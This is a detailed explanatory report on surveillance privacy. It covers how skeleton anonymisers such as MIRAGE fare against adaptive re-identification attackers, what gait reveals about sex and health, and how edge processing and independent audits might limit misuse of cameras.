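Moon and colleagues' method barely protects anyone from an adaptive attacker. Even the fixed attacker does far better in Carr and colleagues' reproduction than the 4.2% in the original paper. The reproduction isn't exact, because Carr and colleagues used different classifiers and halved the weight on staying close to the original skeleton. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the original protection depended heavily on the choice of recogniser.

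MIRAGE does better, but it lowers action recognition by five points. Carr and colleagues also tried stronger adaptive attackers, including two gait recognisers. The most successful was MixFormer, another action network, which identified the right person in 49.3% of clips after longer training. They conclude that MIRAGE "reduces identity leakage" but "does not anonymize".

DisentangledTMR, a larger retargeting network, has the lowest adaptive figure, but retraining makes both the action model and the attacker worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. In practice nobody has to retrain. The fall-detection company could keep its existing model and recognise 75.8% of actions, compared with 55.4% after retraining. An attacker could likewise keep the fixed model and name 22.1% of people, compared with 12.2%. On those figures, retargeting leaks more than the retrained results show but also preserves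 more of the actions, which makes it a serious alternative to MIRAGE for recordings that don't need live analysis. It can't run live because it needs the complete clip, and it also needs a stand-in.

### Why the fixed attacker's failure misleads

A fixed attacker identifies only 10.4% of people from MIRAGE's output, but this figure understates how much identifying information is left. The existing action model also does poorly on these skeletons, with 37.0% accuracy, but retraining brings it back to 83.9%. The skeletons still contain the information about actions, and much of the information about identity, in a form that neither the existing action model nor the fixed attacker was trained to use.

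Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) show in *A False Sense of Privacy* that altered data can defeat a recogniser and still identify people. If software cuts every face photograph into blocks and always rearranges them in the same order, a recogniser trained on ordinary faces will fail completely, but anyone who knows the order can put the blocks back. The researchers also tested six ways of altering the recorded walks of 57 people, such as keeping only the legs, keeping only the changes between poses, or adding noise. One recogniser trained on unaltered walks did no better than chance on any of them. Training it on altered walks showed that most of the methods had left identifying information behind, although the heaviest noise came close to removing it.

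To train an adaptive attacker on MIRAGE, someone needs labelled recordings and access to the anonymiser to run them through. The operator has both, and another customer of the same vendor could have a copy of the software. An employee might need neither, because if he sees the commuter walk in and notes the time, he can label her altered record and train on it.

### People more exposed than the average

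MIRAGE's fixed attackers name a few people much more often than the rest, which an average doesn't show. An average of 10% could mean that everyone has a one-in-ten chance of being named in each clip, or that four people out of 40 are named every time and the rest never. Carr and colleagues tested twelve recognisers and calculated the result for each person separately. The median person was named correctly in 0% to 2.2% of their clips, depending on the recogniser. For the most exposed person, one recogniser reached 43.9%.

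The same two people were the most exposed with seven of the twelve recognisers. Their bodies or movements may be distinctive enough to identify them even after the correction. A less worrying possibility is that an inaccurate recogniser gives the same few names to almost everybody, and so is right whenever one of those people appears. Counting how often the recognisers gave those two names to other people would help show which explanation is correct.

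The figures for individuals cover only fixed attackers, so they don't show who is most at risk from an adaptive one. An operator who tests an anonymiser should look at the worst-protected people as well as the average, because a good average is of little use to someone the software fails to protect.

### Making existing detectors work again

The low accuracy of existing action models is a practical problem for the station, because the outside company's fall detector may stop working on MIRAGE's output if it was trained on ordinary skeletons. The company could run its old training clips through the anonymiser and retrain the detector, but a company with many customers may not want a separate model for each one's privacy settings.

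Lowering β makes the skeletons more familiar to existing models but gives back some of the protection. These results come from a single training run of MIRAGE:

| β | Actions, existing model | People, fixed attacker | People, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.0% | 63.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 77.7% | 33.9% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 19.2% | 48.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.7% | 8.7% | 41.9% |

Raising the correction from 0.5 to 1 lowers the existing model's accuracy by 33 points and the adaptive attacker's by only seven. An operator who can't retrain its detectors would gain little protection from this increase, even though the fixed attacker's results make it look worthwhile.

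### Pantomime and other recent methods

*Pantomime* adds random noise to a compressed form of each pose, because adding it to individual joints produces impossible bodies. The software first fits a digital body model to the skeleton and discards the body's shape. A network trained on a large collection of human movement then compresses each pose into a short list of numbers. The software adds the noise to that list and turns the result back into a pose. Because the network has learned which poses are plausible, the output still resembles a person moving.

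Hanisch, Todt and Strufe tested this on two collections of 50 and 57 people, with an attacker trained on altered data. Before protection, the attacker identified the person in 83% and 96% of clips, respectively. They then increased the noise until the attacker identified about 10% or 20%, so the 10% in their headline result is a level they chose. They measured how much of the movement was left at that level. In a study with 224 participants, people rated one version of *Pantomime* as natural on one collection and middling on the other. They rated skeletons with noise added directly to the joints as close to "very unnatural".

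A target identification rate set using one recogniser may not hold for another. On one version tuned to 20%, a second recogniser identified the person in more than half the clips. The method is also far from ready for use in a station, because fitting the body model to about an hour and a half of recordings took a week and a half on one consumer graphics card.

Other researchers have adapted learned corrections to different kinds of data. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes a network that combines random noise with the movement of a headset and two hand controllers. The network is trained to produce output that shows the same action but seems to come from a different user. *GaitProtector* (2026) alters silhouettes to shift the walker's apparent identity towards that of another chosen person. Dai and Sako (2026), in *Diffusion-Based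 3D Sign Language Motion Anonymization*, study the problem for sign language, where the software must hide the signer's personal style without changing the meaning.

Software that replaces a person's whole appearance in a video has a similar weakness if it keeps their pose. *StablePrivacy* (2026) replaces the people in a video with generated ones, but this reduced a gait recogniser's accuracy only from 24.7% to 13.0%. The recogniser had not been trained on the altered videos, so an attacker who trained on them would probably do better.

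### Is a partial reduction worth having?

The best argument for using MIRAGE is that many attackers won't be adaptive. Somebody who finds an exposed database of altered skeletons, with no copy of the anonymiser and no labelled examples, is in the position of the fixed attacker. Even an adaptive attacker using SGN would be wrong about more than half of the clips, compared with about a quarter for unaltered skeletons. If the fall detector can be retrained, the station gets this protection with a small loss of accuracy.

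The main argument against altering skeletons is that people may trust it too much. Hanisch and colleagues warn that unreliable tests give users a false sense of privacy and lead researchers to build on methods that don't work. An operator that believes its records are anonymous may also keep them for a year instead of a day, or share them with more companies.

That would undo much of the benefit, because an attacker can combine clips. Suppose SGN has a 43.4% chance of identifying the commuter correctly each time she crosses the concourse, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 39 people. After ten crossings, its most frequent answer would be correct more than 90% of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so some people would stay hidden however often they came. But the *Pantomime* tests also showed that combining clips helps. Taking a majority vote over all of a person's clips could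 raise the attacker's accuracy to 100% if it was already fairly accurate on single clips, though voting helped only slightly with the best versions when the noise had cut accuracy to 10%.

A partial reduction is therefore useful if the operator still treats the records as identifiable, but it can be worse than no reduction if the operator uses it to justify keeping more of them. Carr and colleagues similarly recommend combining MIRAGE with limits on access and storage, and say that operators shouldn't describe it to the public as anonymisation.

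### Conditions nobody has tested

MIRAGE also reduced identification in larger groups. An adaptive attacker's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 36.5% on a dataset of 106 people, and from 45.6% to 17.8% on another of 100. However, Carr and colleagues trained a new anonymiser for each dataset, so these results don't show that one trained in a laboratory would work at a station. According to Ul Amin and colleagues, fewer than 15% of the papers they reviewed check whether a method works on a different dataset.

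All the identification tests used closed sets, so they don't measure how often an attacker would name passers-by who aren't in the gallery. Hanisch and colleagues found that small groups are harder to protect because each person has fewer lookalikes, so an anonymiser that works on a concourse may fail in an office of eight people. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on movement privacy in virtual and augmented reality in *SoK* and found that researchers handle both group size and the attacker's abilities inconsistently.

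Linking also needs a better test. Carr and colleagues' linking program was right for about 67% of pairs of original skeletons and 50.2% of pairs from MIRAGE, where guessing would be right for 50%. But they had trained it only on original skeletons. Because retraining helped the naming attacks so much, a retrained linking program might still link the commuter's Monday crossing to her Friday one.

Carr and colleagues didn't test whether their altered skeletons still reveal sex, age or illness. MIRAGE is trained to hide identity, so it may leave in a limp that several people share. Carr and colleagues also used one skeleton per clip. On a crowded platform, the tracker may swap two people halfway through a clip, and MIRAGE would then base its corrections for one person on the other's movements.

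The skeletons came from depth sensors in a laboratory and were much cleaner than skeletons from station cameras would be. Errors in the station skeletons might hide some of the commuter's identity before MIRAGE alters them, or they might lead MIRAGE to make corrections that hide a fall. Running ordinary station footage through a pose estimator and then MIRAGE would show which effect is larger.

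## What posture and movement reveal about sex, age, health and intentions

Carr and colleagues didn't design MIRAGE to prevent attribute inference, such as deducing an illness from a limp. Such inference can harm people even when nobody identifies them. If software flags a commuter as suspicious, a guard can stop her without knowing who she is. She may miss her train, and other passengers will see her being stopped. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) describes how staff at a London supermarket escorted Monia Indge out and banned her from the chain's shops nationwide after confusing her with someone else whom a facial recognition alert had flagged. An alert from a skeleton system could make that mistake easier, because the guard might get a place and a time but no picture.

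### Sex and age

Men and women differ on average in both build and walking style. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) cites Nikolaus Troje's finding that a walker's sex shows more clearly in movement than in skeletal structure. Retargeting, which transfers a person's movements to a stand-in with a different body, may therefore preserve the stronger clue to that person's sex.

Some of the most systematic recent measurements come from wearable sensors, not cameras. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) examined models trained only to tell people apart by their gait, using data from motion sensors worn on the body. The researchers trained several small classifiers to predict sex from the models' embeddings of people whose sex they knew, and reported the best result. Among 640 people, half of them men, the predictions were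 right 61.9% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the gait model. In a group of 53 people, the range was 50.2% to 70.4%, while always answering "man" would have been right about 57% of the time.

The choice of model therefore matters, because a developer could give up a little recognition accuracy and reveal much less about sex. In the smaller group, the most accurate recogniser had an equal error rate of 0.62%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 0.62% of strangers and wrongly rejected the right person 0.62% of the time. Its embeddings gave the 70.4% result for sex. The next best recogniser had an equal error rate of 2.08%, but its embeddings predicted sex correctly only 56.0% of the time, no better than always answering "man".

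Exact age seems harder to infer. *A-GE* (2026) describes a system that uses six seconds of motion-sensor readings to check whether a user is above an age limit. The same readings contained some further information about exact age, but the errors were too large for the predictions to be much use. Cameras may do better because they also record height and stoop, and the largest gait collection, OU-ISIR LP-Age, includes the walkers' ages. Telling a child from an adult is probably easier than telling whether the commuter is 35 or 45.

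There is little good evidence on how much a skeleton hides compared with the original image. *Being Watched*, a poster by researchers at UT Austin, compares the two on HMDB51, a public collection of short video clips. The score for predicting sex fell from 100% on the original videos to 25.1% on skeletons, for skin colour from 100% to 33.6%, and for nudity from 100% to 33.5%. The score for action recognition fell from 50.9% to 15.8%.

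A large drop is plausible for skin colour, since joint positions don't contain it, but the figures are hard to trust. All three skeleton scores match those of a different technique to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying mistake. The poster also gives no chance levels. If 25.1% is the accuracy on a choice between two sexes, reversing every answer would give 74.9%. A better comparison would train one sex classifier on images and another on skeletons of the same people, then report both accuracies beside the chance level.

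### Parkinson's disease and other gait disorders

Movement can show illness more clearly than sex. Parkinson's disease often shortens a person's steps, slows their walk and reduces the swing of their arms. Software can calculate all three from a skeleton and give them to a classifier. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2025 systematic review, includes a study whose measurements from smartphone video differed from those of a laboratory motion-capture system by about 1 cm for step length and 4° for arm swing.

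An accuracy figure for diagnosis depends on the mix of people in the test. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Parkinson’s Disease Detection via Bilateral Gait Camera Sensor Fusion Using CMSA-Net*, collected gait videos with a hospital, and 304 of their samples came from healthy people and 84 from patients. A program that always answered "healthy" would be right for 78% of them. The table gives this kind of baseline for three studies in the review that used ordinary cameras and OpenPose, a common pose estimator:

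| Patients | People without the disease | Always choosing the larger group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 48 | 59% | about 87%* |
| 34 | 36 | 51% | 95.8% |
| 14 | 16 | 53% | up to 99.4% |

*Calculated from the study's detection rates for each group.

The smallest study has the highest accuracy, which is a reason for caution because a classifier can overfit to a sample of 30 people. Camera position may also matter. *Assessment of temporospatial and kinematic gait parameters using human pose estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured 24 people with early Parkinson's from near the front and from the side because the effect of viewpoint was still unclear.

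Even a good classifier would be a poor way to find patients in a crowd. The largest of the three studies detected 84.6% of patients and correctly cleared 89.6% of the others. If a share p of passers-by have the disease, the share of flagged people who really have it is

0.846p / (0.846p + 0.104(1 − p))

Suppose 30 out of 10,000 people crossing the concourse have Parkinson's. The software would flag about 25 of them, along with 1,037 people who don't have it, so only one in 42 flagged people would have the disease. The real result would probably be worse, because arthritis, a sprained ankle or a heavy suitcase also changes how people walk, and a classifier trained to separate patients from volunteers may not be able to distinguish these changes from Parkinson's.

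The risk is greater for someone whose records the operator can link. An attacker with a year of the commuter's skeletons could see that her steps were getting shorter, which is more informative than comparing her with strangers. An employer with cameras in a corridor could do the same to its staff.

An attacker could adapt existing software to infer health from skeletons. *Your turn* describes an earlier project that retrained ST-GCN, an action-recognition network, on skeletons from a depth camera to predict doctors' ratings of patients' gait. A station that keeps skeletons to detect falls has the same kind of data. Researchers may even describe software for detecting illness as privacy-preserving, as in *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence*, which concerns phone videos. That description can be accurate about faces even though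 the data still contains health information.

### Measuring a limp and guessing at anger

A member of staff could check physical facts such as a fall, a limp or a walking speed. Any software estimate of a state of mind, such as anger or an intention to steal, is a guess, because the movements it is based on have many other causes. A commuter striding along with clenched fists may be furious, or she may be cold and hurrying for a train.

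Accuracy figures for emotion recognition can hide the difference between how people feel and how they look to others. In 2020, Uttaran Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a network to classify the skeletons of walking people as happy, sad, angry or neutral. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the correct answers came from people who had watched the walks and judged the emotion, so the network had learned to predict those judgments.

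Observers can be wrong about what someone feels, and software trained on their answers will repeat their mistakes. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons. Walking might be a better guide to emotion than the face, but showing this would require independent evidence of what the walkers felt. EU law bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

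Theft is easier to verify than anger, because staff can find out whether someone paid, but the best detector in the shop study by Yao and colleagues still did far worse on real thefts than on acted ones. People have also done poorly at reading intentions. The US Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on officers who watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from such behaviour at a rate equal to or slightly better than chance.

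Software might pick up cues that people miss. But if it is trained on clips that guards labelled "suspicious", high accuracy shows only that its predictions match the guards' judgments. To test it fairly, researchers would record its predictions, leave the customers alone and check afterwards who had stolen anything.

### Predicting who wants to cross the road

Some intentions can be verified within seconds. Las Vegas has two projects that detect pedestrians at crossings, and press coverage has greatly exaggerated one project's ability to infer what people intend. Jalopnik's *New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact* reported that a system at 16 intersections uses people's body movements and facial expressions to determine whether they want to cross.

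The company's own account, Intelligent Security Systems' *Las Vegas pilots SecurOS® Soffit to enhance pedestrian safety* (2026), is more modest. It describes the product as a light at a single intersection, First Street and Ogden Avenue, that detects approaching pedestrians and follows them across with LED beams so that drivers notice them. Security Today's *Las Vegas Deploys AI Lighting to Protect Downtown Pedestrians* (2026) also places it at that one intersection. Neither account mentions facial expressions.

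The figure of 16 probably comes from a separate project for traffic signals, which the city announced in *City To Test New Safety Technology* (City of Las Vegas, 2024). KTNV's *Las Vegas tests AI technology to improve pedestrian safety* describes 16 "smart signals" that detect people waiting and adjust the traffic flow. Both projects can work from where people are standing and which way they are moving. If the software wrongly predicts that the commuter will cross, it causes a few seconds of unnecessary light or a short delay for drivers, whereas a wrong prediction that she will steal could get her searched.

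The signals project also offers two ways to help people who walk slowly. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the system would use pedestrians' speed to adjust the signal timing, which could help older people and those with mobility problems. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Million-dollar AI project coming to streets of downtown Las Vegas*, vulnerable people could also get more time to cross with a government-issued concession card. Cardholders declare their own need, so the software doesn't have to infer it. But a card may be tied to a name, so a stored log of card use could expose more than a speed measurement that the system deletes once the person has crossed.

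Jalopnik's point about data is stronger than its point about body language. Intelligent Security Systems also sells facial recognition, and its website has little information about what data the company keeps.

### Disabled people and repeated false alarms

An anomaly detector may repeatedly flag other people besides wheelchair users. Suppose it wrongly flags the commuter once in 500 crossings and a man with a walking frame once in ten. If each crosses the concourse twice a day for 250 days a year, she gets one false alarm a year and he gets 50. The overall figures would barely show this difference. If one passenger in 200 uses a frame, the average false alarm rate is only 0.25%, compared with 0.2% for the commuter.

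Each alarm might bring a staff member over to ask whether he is all right or what he is doing there. Some people would occasionally welcome being asked if they are all right, but hardly anyone would want it every week.

Software can learn how people move with walking aids if its training data includes people who use them. *Skeleton-Based Posture Classification to Promote Safer Walker-Assisted Gait in Older Adults* (2026) reports a network that identified which walker a person was using from joint positions with 96.7% accuracy, although a skeleton doesn't include the walker. Its accuracy on posture fell from 90.0% during training and validation to 76.0% in the final predictions, so even a specialised system can do much worse on new recordings.

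The simplest remedy is to include people with walking aids in the footage used to teach the detector what normal movement looks like. It can then treat their gait as ordinary without recording who is disabled, though it may become less sensitive to a passenger who is staggering and about to collapse. If the software instead recognises walking aids and cancels the alarm, it has to infer disability, and it could record that inference at every crossing. Exempting the man personally would require the system to recognise him each day, so he could avoid the alarms only by letting it link his crossings over time.

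### When the operator keeps only a label

Operators can reply that they store only a word such as "fall" or "loitering", not images or skeletons. This limits what an attacker can learn later, because the attacker would not have a year of skeletons to test for signs of Parkinson's.

But the commuter may want to keep the label itself private. One fall might mean only that the stairs were wet, but four in three months under the same global number suggest a health problem. An employee who helped her up after one of those falls can work out whose number it is. Labels are also easier to misuse than skeletons, because finding everyone who fell takes one database search and no knowledge of gait.

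The label "loitering" implies bad intent, but the camera has measured only that somebody stood near the ticket machines for 12 minutes. They may have been waiting for a friend, resting a painful hip or sheltering because they had nowhere else to go. "Stationary for 12 minutes" would be more accurate and give staff less reason to suspect them.

Labels such as "aggressive" are also hard to challenge if the operator deletes the footage to protect privacy. A commuter who was waving to someone across the concourse can no longer show this, and the label presents an uncertain score as a fact about her. The operator could keep the clip briefly so that she can challenge the label, though this means storing more about her, or it could avoid labelling states of mind at all. Fall alerts don't have this problem, because staff can see within minutes whether an alert was right. Once they have helped the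 person who fell, the station needs only a count of falls on each staircase, without the person's identifying number or the time.

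## Processing on the camera: what never leaves the device and who can check

An operator that keeps only a label such as "fall" still has to film people to produce it. With edge processing, a computer in or beside the camera analyses the video, deletes it and sends only the results onward. In *Blinkering Surveillance*, Senior, Pankanti and colleagues at IBM (2003) described PrivacyCam, a camera that removes intrusive detail from its video before releasing it. They also asked what guarantee people have that nobody is recording the video or using it for another purpose, and providing that guarantee has proved harder than providing the camera.

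### One frame, from exposure to deletion

In the tracking system REVAMP²T, a small Nvidia computer beside each camera does most of the processing. When a commuter walks in, the camera's sensor collects light for a few thousandths of a second, and the computer stores the picture in its working memory. A colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 million bytes.

Neural networks then process the picture, a step called inference. In *REVAMP²T* (Neff, Mendieta and colleagues, 2019), a pose estimator first finds her joints. In tests, the program accepted a detection as a person if at least five joints had a confidence of 0.5 or more. A second network turns the part of the picture that contains her into an embedding of 1,280 numbers. The program compares this embedding with those of people who were near the same spot moments earlier, then gives her either an existing ID number or a new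 one.

The device then deletes the picture. On most computers, deletion only marks the memory as free, so the picture stays there until new data overwrites it or the power goes off. A copy could survive if the software wrote its working memory to permanent storage, as some computers do after a crash. Neff and colleagues write that image data never reaches permanent storage in their system.

Finally, the device sends a message to a server that coordinates all the cameras. At two bytes per number, the embedding takes 2,560 bytes, about 1/2,400 the size of the picture. Neff and colleagues say that only embeddings, impersonal ID numbers and system metadata leave the device. But they also say that the server's database holds the same information as the device's, which includes bounding boxes and joint positions, so the commuter's skeleton may leave the camera too.

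Operators also have a financial reason to choose this design. Neff and colleagues estimate that equipment for 64 cameras would cost $49,800, compared with $91,800 if the cameras streamed video to a server for analysis.

### Four kinds of output

Systems differ in what they send, and also in what happens when the software fails to detect somebody:

| What leaves the camera | What a thief could take from the central store | If the software misses the commuter |
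|---|---|---|
| Full video | her face, clothes and surroundings | she is visible anyway |
| Obscured video | the scene, with people covered or altered | she may be left visible |
| Per-person metadata | her times, positions and description | she has no record for that moment |
| Counts only | totals | the total is one too low |

REVAMP²T sends metadata about each person. In a test on eight campus cameras, it scored 74.8% on a measure that combines wrong and missed matches, against 79.1% for a system that analysed recordings afterwards on more powerful hardware. Missed detections caused 59% of REVAMP²T's missed matches. A missed detection makes its tracking worse but doesn't expose anyone, whereas in a system that obscures video it could leave a person's face visible.

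"Edge" processing can also happen on a local server instead of the camera. In the system designed by Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, the cameras send ordinary video to a local server, which keeps the per-person records and passes its results to a cloud service that supplies a phone app. Someone who broke into the cloud service would find mostly statistics and alerts, but someone who tapped an unencrypted cable between a camera and the server would get the full video. An operator that advertises edge processing should therefore name the last machine that receives the video.

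### People the software fails to cover

PrivacyLens, a prototype from the University of Michigan, combines a colour camera with a thermal one. A detector called YOLO draws boxes around people in the colour image, while another program marks every pixel in the thermal image that is close to human skin temperature. The device removes everything that either method marks, plus a margin around the warm areas. Using both methods can catch what one misses, such as a cold hand in the thermal image or a person facing away in the colour image. The device can also draw a stick figure where each person was.

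Iravantchi, Krolikowski and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, tested it in an office atrium, a family's living room and a public park. Annotators compared 3,261 processed images of people with the originals, looking for any trace of face, skin colour, hair colour, gender or body shape. The researchers also tested two detectors that used only the colour images:

| Method | Images with all five features removed | Images with a person missed entirely |
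|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | 97.8% | 0% |
| YOLO alone | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Detectron2 alone | 39.1% | 3.1% |

When other annotators checked for leaks without seeing the originals, as a thief would have to, the figure for PrivacyLens rose to 99.1%. Enlarging the detectors' boxes by 14% raised the figure to 65.8% for YOLO and 87.4% for Detectron2, but this didn't help people the detectors had missed entirely, because they had no boxes.

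Small error rates add up in video, and one clear frame of the commuter's face may be enough to identify her. If she is in view for a minute at eight frames a second, about 15 of the 480 frames would show her uncovered at Detectron2's error rate, and about 70 at YOLO's. Real failures cluster because the detectors miss people more often when they are in particular postures or facing away, so many passengers would have no exposed frames and others would have long runs of them.

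PrivacyLens's zero failures are encouraging but don't prove that it never misses anyone. Even if all 3,261 images were independent, a true failure rate of about one in 1,100 could have produced no failures. The images weren't independent, because about two-thirds of them came from a single hour in one living room. Detecting people in a station would also be harder, because glass blocks the heat that the thermal camera detects and a person 50 metres away is only about one thermal pixel wide. Iravantchi and colleagues show examples in which these problems left people's legs visible.

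The list of five features also leaves out gait. An image with a stick figure could pass the annotators' test and still contain the joint positions that gait recognisers use. But the stick figures keep much of the video's usefulness. When ten volunteers sat, lay down, walked and fell, an existing activity detector run on the stick-figure video gave matching labels for 178 of the 198 events it had found in the original.

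Iravantchi and colleagues exclude surveillance and public safety from their design because, they say, those tasks require people's identities. But one of their examples comes from public transport, where someone at Boston's transit authority shared a video of a woman falling down an escalator. Copies are still online. An employee who is only checking whether the escalator is running doesn't need to see who is on it.

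### A filter for the whole picture

Another way to avoid leaving people uncovered is to alter the entire frame without first looking for people. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2021), in *Privacy Aware Person Detection in Surveillance Data*, trained a small network to do this. The training resembles MIRAGE's, except that the opposing network tries to restore the original frame instead of identifying people. The filter learns to minimise

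detection error − restoration error

where the first term measures how badly an ordinary person detector does on the filtered frame, and the second is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the restored ones. It therefore learns to keep what the detector needs and destroy the rest. The developers then install the filter on the camera, which sends filtered video to a detector in the cloud.

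*Privacy-Preserving Visual Analysis*, by De Coninck, Wang and colleagues, tested a later version of the filter against an adaptive attacker, a network trained on filtered images to recognise attributes such as age, sex and clothing. On one campus camera, the attacker's accuracy averaged 57.2%, compared with 76.9% on the original images and 50% for guessing. The detector still found most of the people. With blurring that preserved detection about equally well, the attacker's accuracy was 73.2%. With DeepPrivacy2, which finds people and replaces them with generated ones, it was 63.6%, partly because DeepPrivacy2 missed over a third of the people. Some of those misses may reflect a difference between detectors, since another detector had supplied the list of people to find.

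These results are good for hiding attributes in single frames, though on another dataset the attacker still reached about 66%. They don't show whether the filter prevents someone from naming people or linking sightings of them. The 2021 paper describes the filtered people as silhouettes, and most of the best gait recognisers work from sequences of silhouettes. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens left proving that the filter can't be reversed to future work.

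Changing the detector can break the system. The 2021 filter worked well with several detectors it hadn't been trained with, but the later one didn't. On the same campus camera, detection accuracy fell from about 89% to 24% when the researchers switched to a small version of YOLO. An operator that upgrades its detector may need a new filter, and would then have to repeat the privacy tests.

It is also unclear how many stations need a filter. The filter took 5.5 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia edge computer. The small YOLO detector took 20.4 milliseconds on the same machine, which is fast enough to analyse 49 frames a second locally and send only a count. De Coninck, Wang and colleagues prefer the cloud because computing there is cheaper and easier to maintain. That is a fair argument for cameras with very weak processors, but for a station that wants only occupancy figures, sending counts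 exposes much less.

### Which attackers edge processing stops

Edge processing is most useful against someone who breaks into a central store, because the store contains no video to steal. It also protects against interception in transit, though encryption would provide much of that protection even for full video. In both cases the attacker may still get metadata, which has its own risks.

Someone who takes control of the camera is harder to stop. Neff and colleagues include physical access among the threats they address, and argue that retrieving images would require fundamentally changing how the system works, but an intruder who can replace the software can do that. The intruder could then save every new frame but couldn't recover earlier ones, so edge processing still limits how much can be stolen. Iravantchi and colleagues instead assume that nobody has tampered with the device or broken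 into its software.

The operator controls the passwords, updates and settings, so it could start saving video without breaking in and without anyone on the concourse noticing. Some commercial products make this especially easy. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe a masking feature from Milestone Systems that keeps the original video accessible and lets the user turn off the blurring.

### A new purpose for the same camera

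The hardest case is an operator that keeps its promise for years and then wants to use the cameras for something else. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens call this "function creep" and designed their filter partly to prevent it. Such a change is easy with many new cameras because they already include facial recognition as an option.

*Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (Liberty Investigates, August 2026) reported that, in England, North Tyneside council had enabled facial recognition on 193 cameras and Preston council on 130. Some other councils had such cameras but hadn't used facial recognition. Cameras of this type may also have functions for detecting weapons, trespassing or "aggressive behaviour", and the user chooses which to switch on.

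North Tyneside confirmed that it runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston said its only watchlist was for people banned from the town hall and was on an indoor camera, which it later said was in a centre where residents go for help with welfare and benefits. It is unclear what facial recognition does on Preston's other cameras, which have no list to compare faces with. Neither council consulted the public before introducing the technology.

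Outsiders struggle to find out even which councils use facial recognition. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they did, then told Liberty Investigates that they didn't. When somebody asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, whether it was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras, the outcome was "Information not held" (ICO, 2026). Councils want clearer rules, according to *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026).

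Edge processing doesn't prevent this change of purpose and may make it easier. A camera with a powerful enough processor can compare every face with a watchlist internally and send out only an alert. Its operator could then truthfully say that no images leave the device. A useful privacy promise must therefore also specify which analyses the camera may run.

### How outsiders could check

Even confirming that a camera is off can be hard. Seattle remotely cut power to police cameras near its stadiums after the city's last World Cup match in 2026. PubliCola's *Wilson Turns Off Stadium Surveillance Cameras* reported that activists filmed a unit that was still plugged in and wanted proof that workers had disconnected the cables. The mayor's office replied that other electronics in the cabinets might have power but the cameras didn't. Deletion is harder to check, because an outsider can't see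 it happen and nobody can prove that no copy exists.

The strongest evidence is hardware that can't do what the operator has promised not to do. The thermal sensor in PrivacyLens has only 160 by 120 pixels, which Iravantchi and colleagues say is too few for facial recognition. If a station used this sensor without the colour camera, an inspector could open the device and confirm what was inside. A depth sensor with a colour camera that is only switched off would fail that inspection.

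A slow connection can also limit what leaves the device. PrivacyLens sends about 1.7 million bits per frame, so a link that carries 1,000 bits per second would take 28 minutes to send one frame. The same link could send a 1,280-number embedding in about 20 seconds. A slow link can therefore rule out live video, but it doesn't stop the device from sending descriptions of people or storing images for somebody to collect.

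Signed software protects against unauthorised changes. The developer computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with a secret key. The camera checks the signature before running the program. A valid signature proves that the program came from whoever holds the key and hasn't been altered since, but not that it deletes anything. If facial recognition is a setting, the same signed program may run with it on or off.

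Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a camera has loaded. The outsider sends the camera a random number, and a protected chip signs that number together with hashes of the software. The number is new each time, so the camera can't reuse an old answer. The outsider compares the hashes with those of a published program. If experts can read that program's source code, and the hashes also cover its settings, this is good evidence that the camera started with software that deletes its images. Attestation can't rule out a second camera on the same pole or a later break-in through a bug.

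A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software can't read, could protect the images while the program analyses them. De Coninck, Wang and colleagues made their filter small partly because these environments have little memory, but they haven't yet tested it in one.

Logs can show who changed a setting and when. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If an outside body keeps copies, the operator can't secretly rewrite the log. But checking the log shows only that the entries haven't changed since they were written. Faulty or rigged software could record "frame deleted" and keep the frame.

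### Unannounced audits

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. The city's AI systems would sit behind a firewall run by an independent body, the Recorder. Before releasing any output, the operator would have to declare its purpose and which cameras and times it covered. The Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and write its decision to a tamper-resistant ledger, without seeing the output. Fujii proposes spot checks to catch false records.

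The Recorder can't tell whether a declaration is true. An operator could say that it was looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. To catch this, auditors would arrive unannounced and compare the declaration with what the operator actually released. Fujii told Zorz that the expected cost of getting caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse:

chance of detection × penalty > benefit

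Suppose auditors check a random 1% of releases and always recognise a false declaration. Someone who lies once has a 1% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the benefit to deter them. If an operator lies 200 times, the chance that auditors find at least one lie is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Such audits would probably expose routine misuse but would rarely catch an employee who looks up a former partner once.

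An operator that bypasses the firewall leaves no record for auditors to check, so detecting the bypass depends on conventional security. The Recorder could also become too close to the organisations it oversees. The plan includes no check on whether the rules are fair, so if a city allowed discriminatory searches, the Recorder would approve them.

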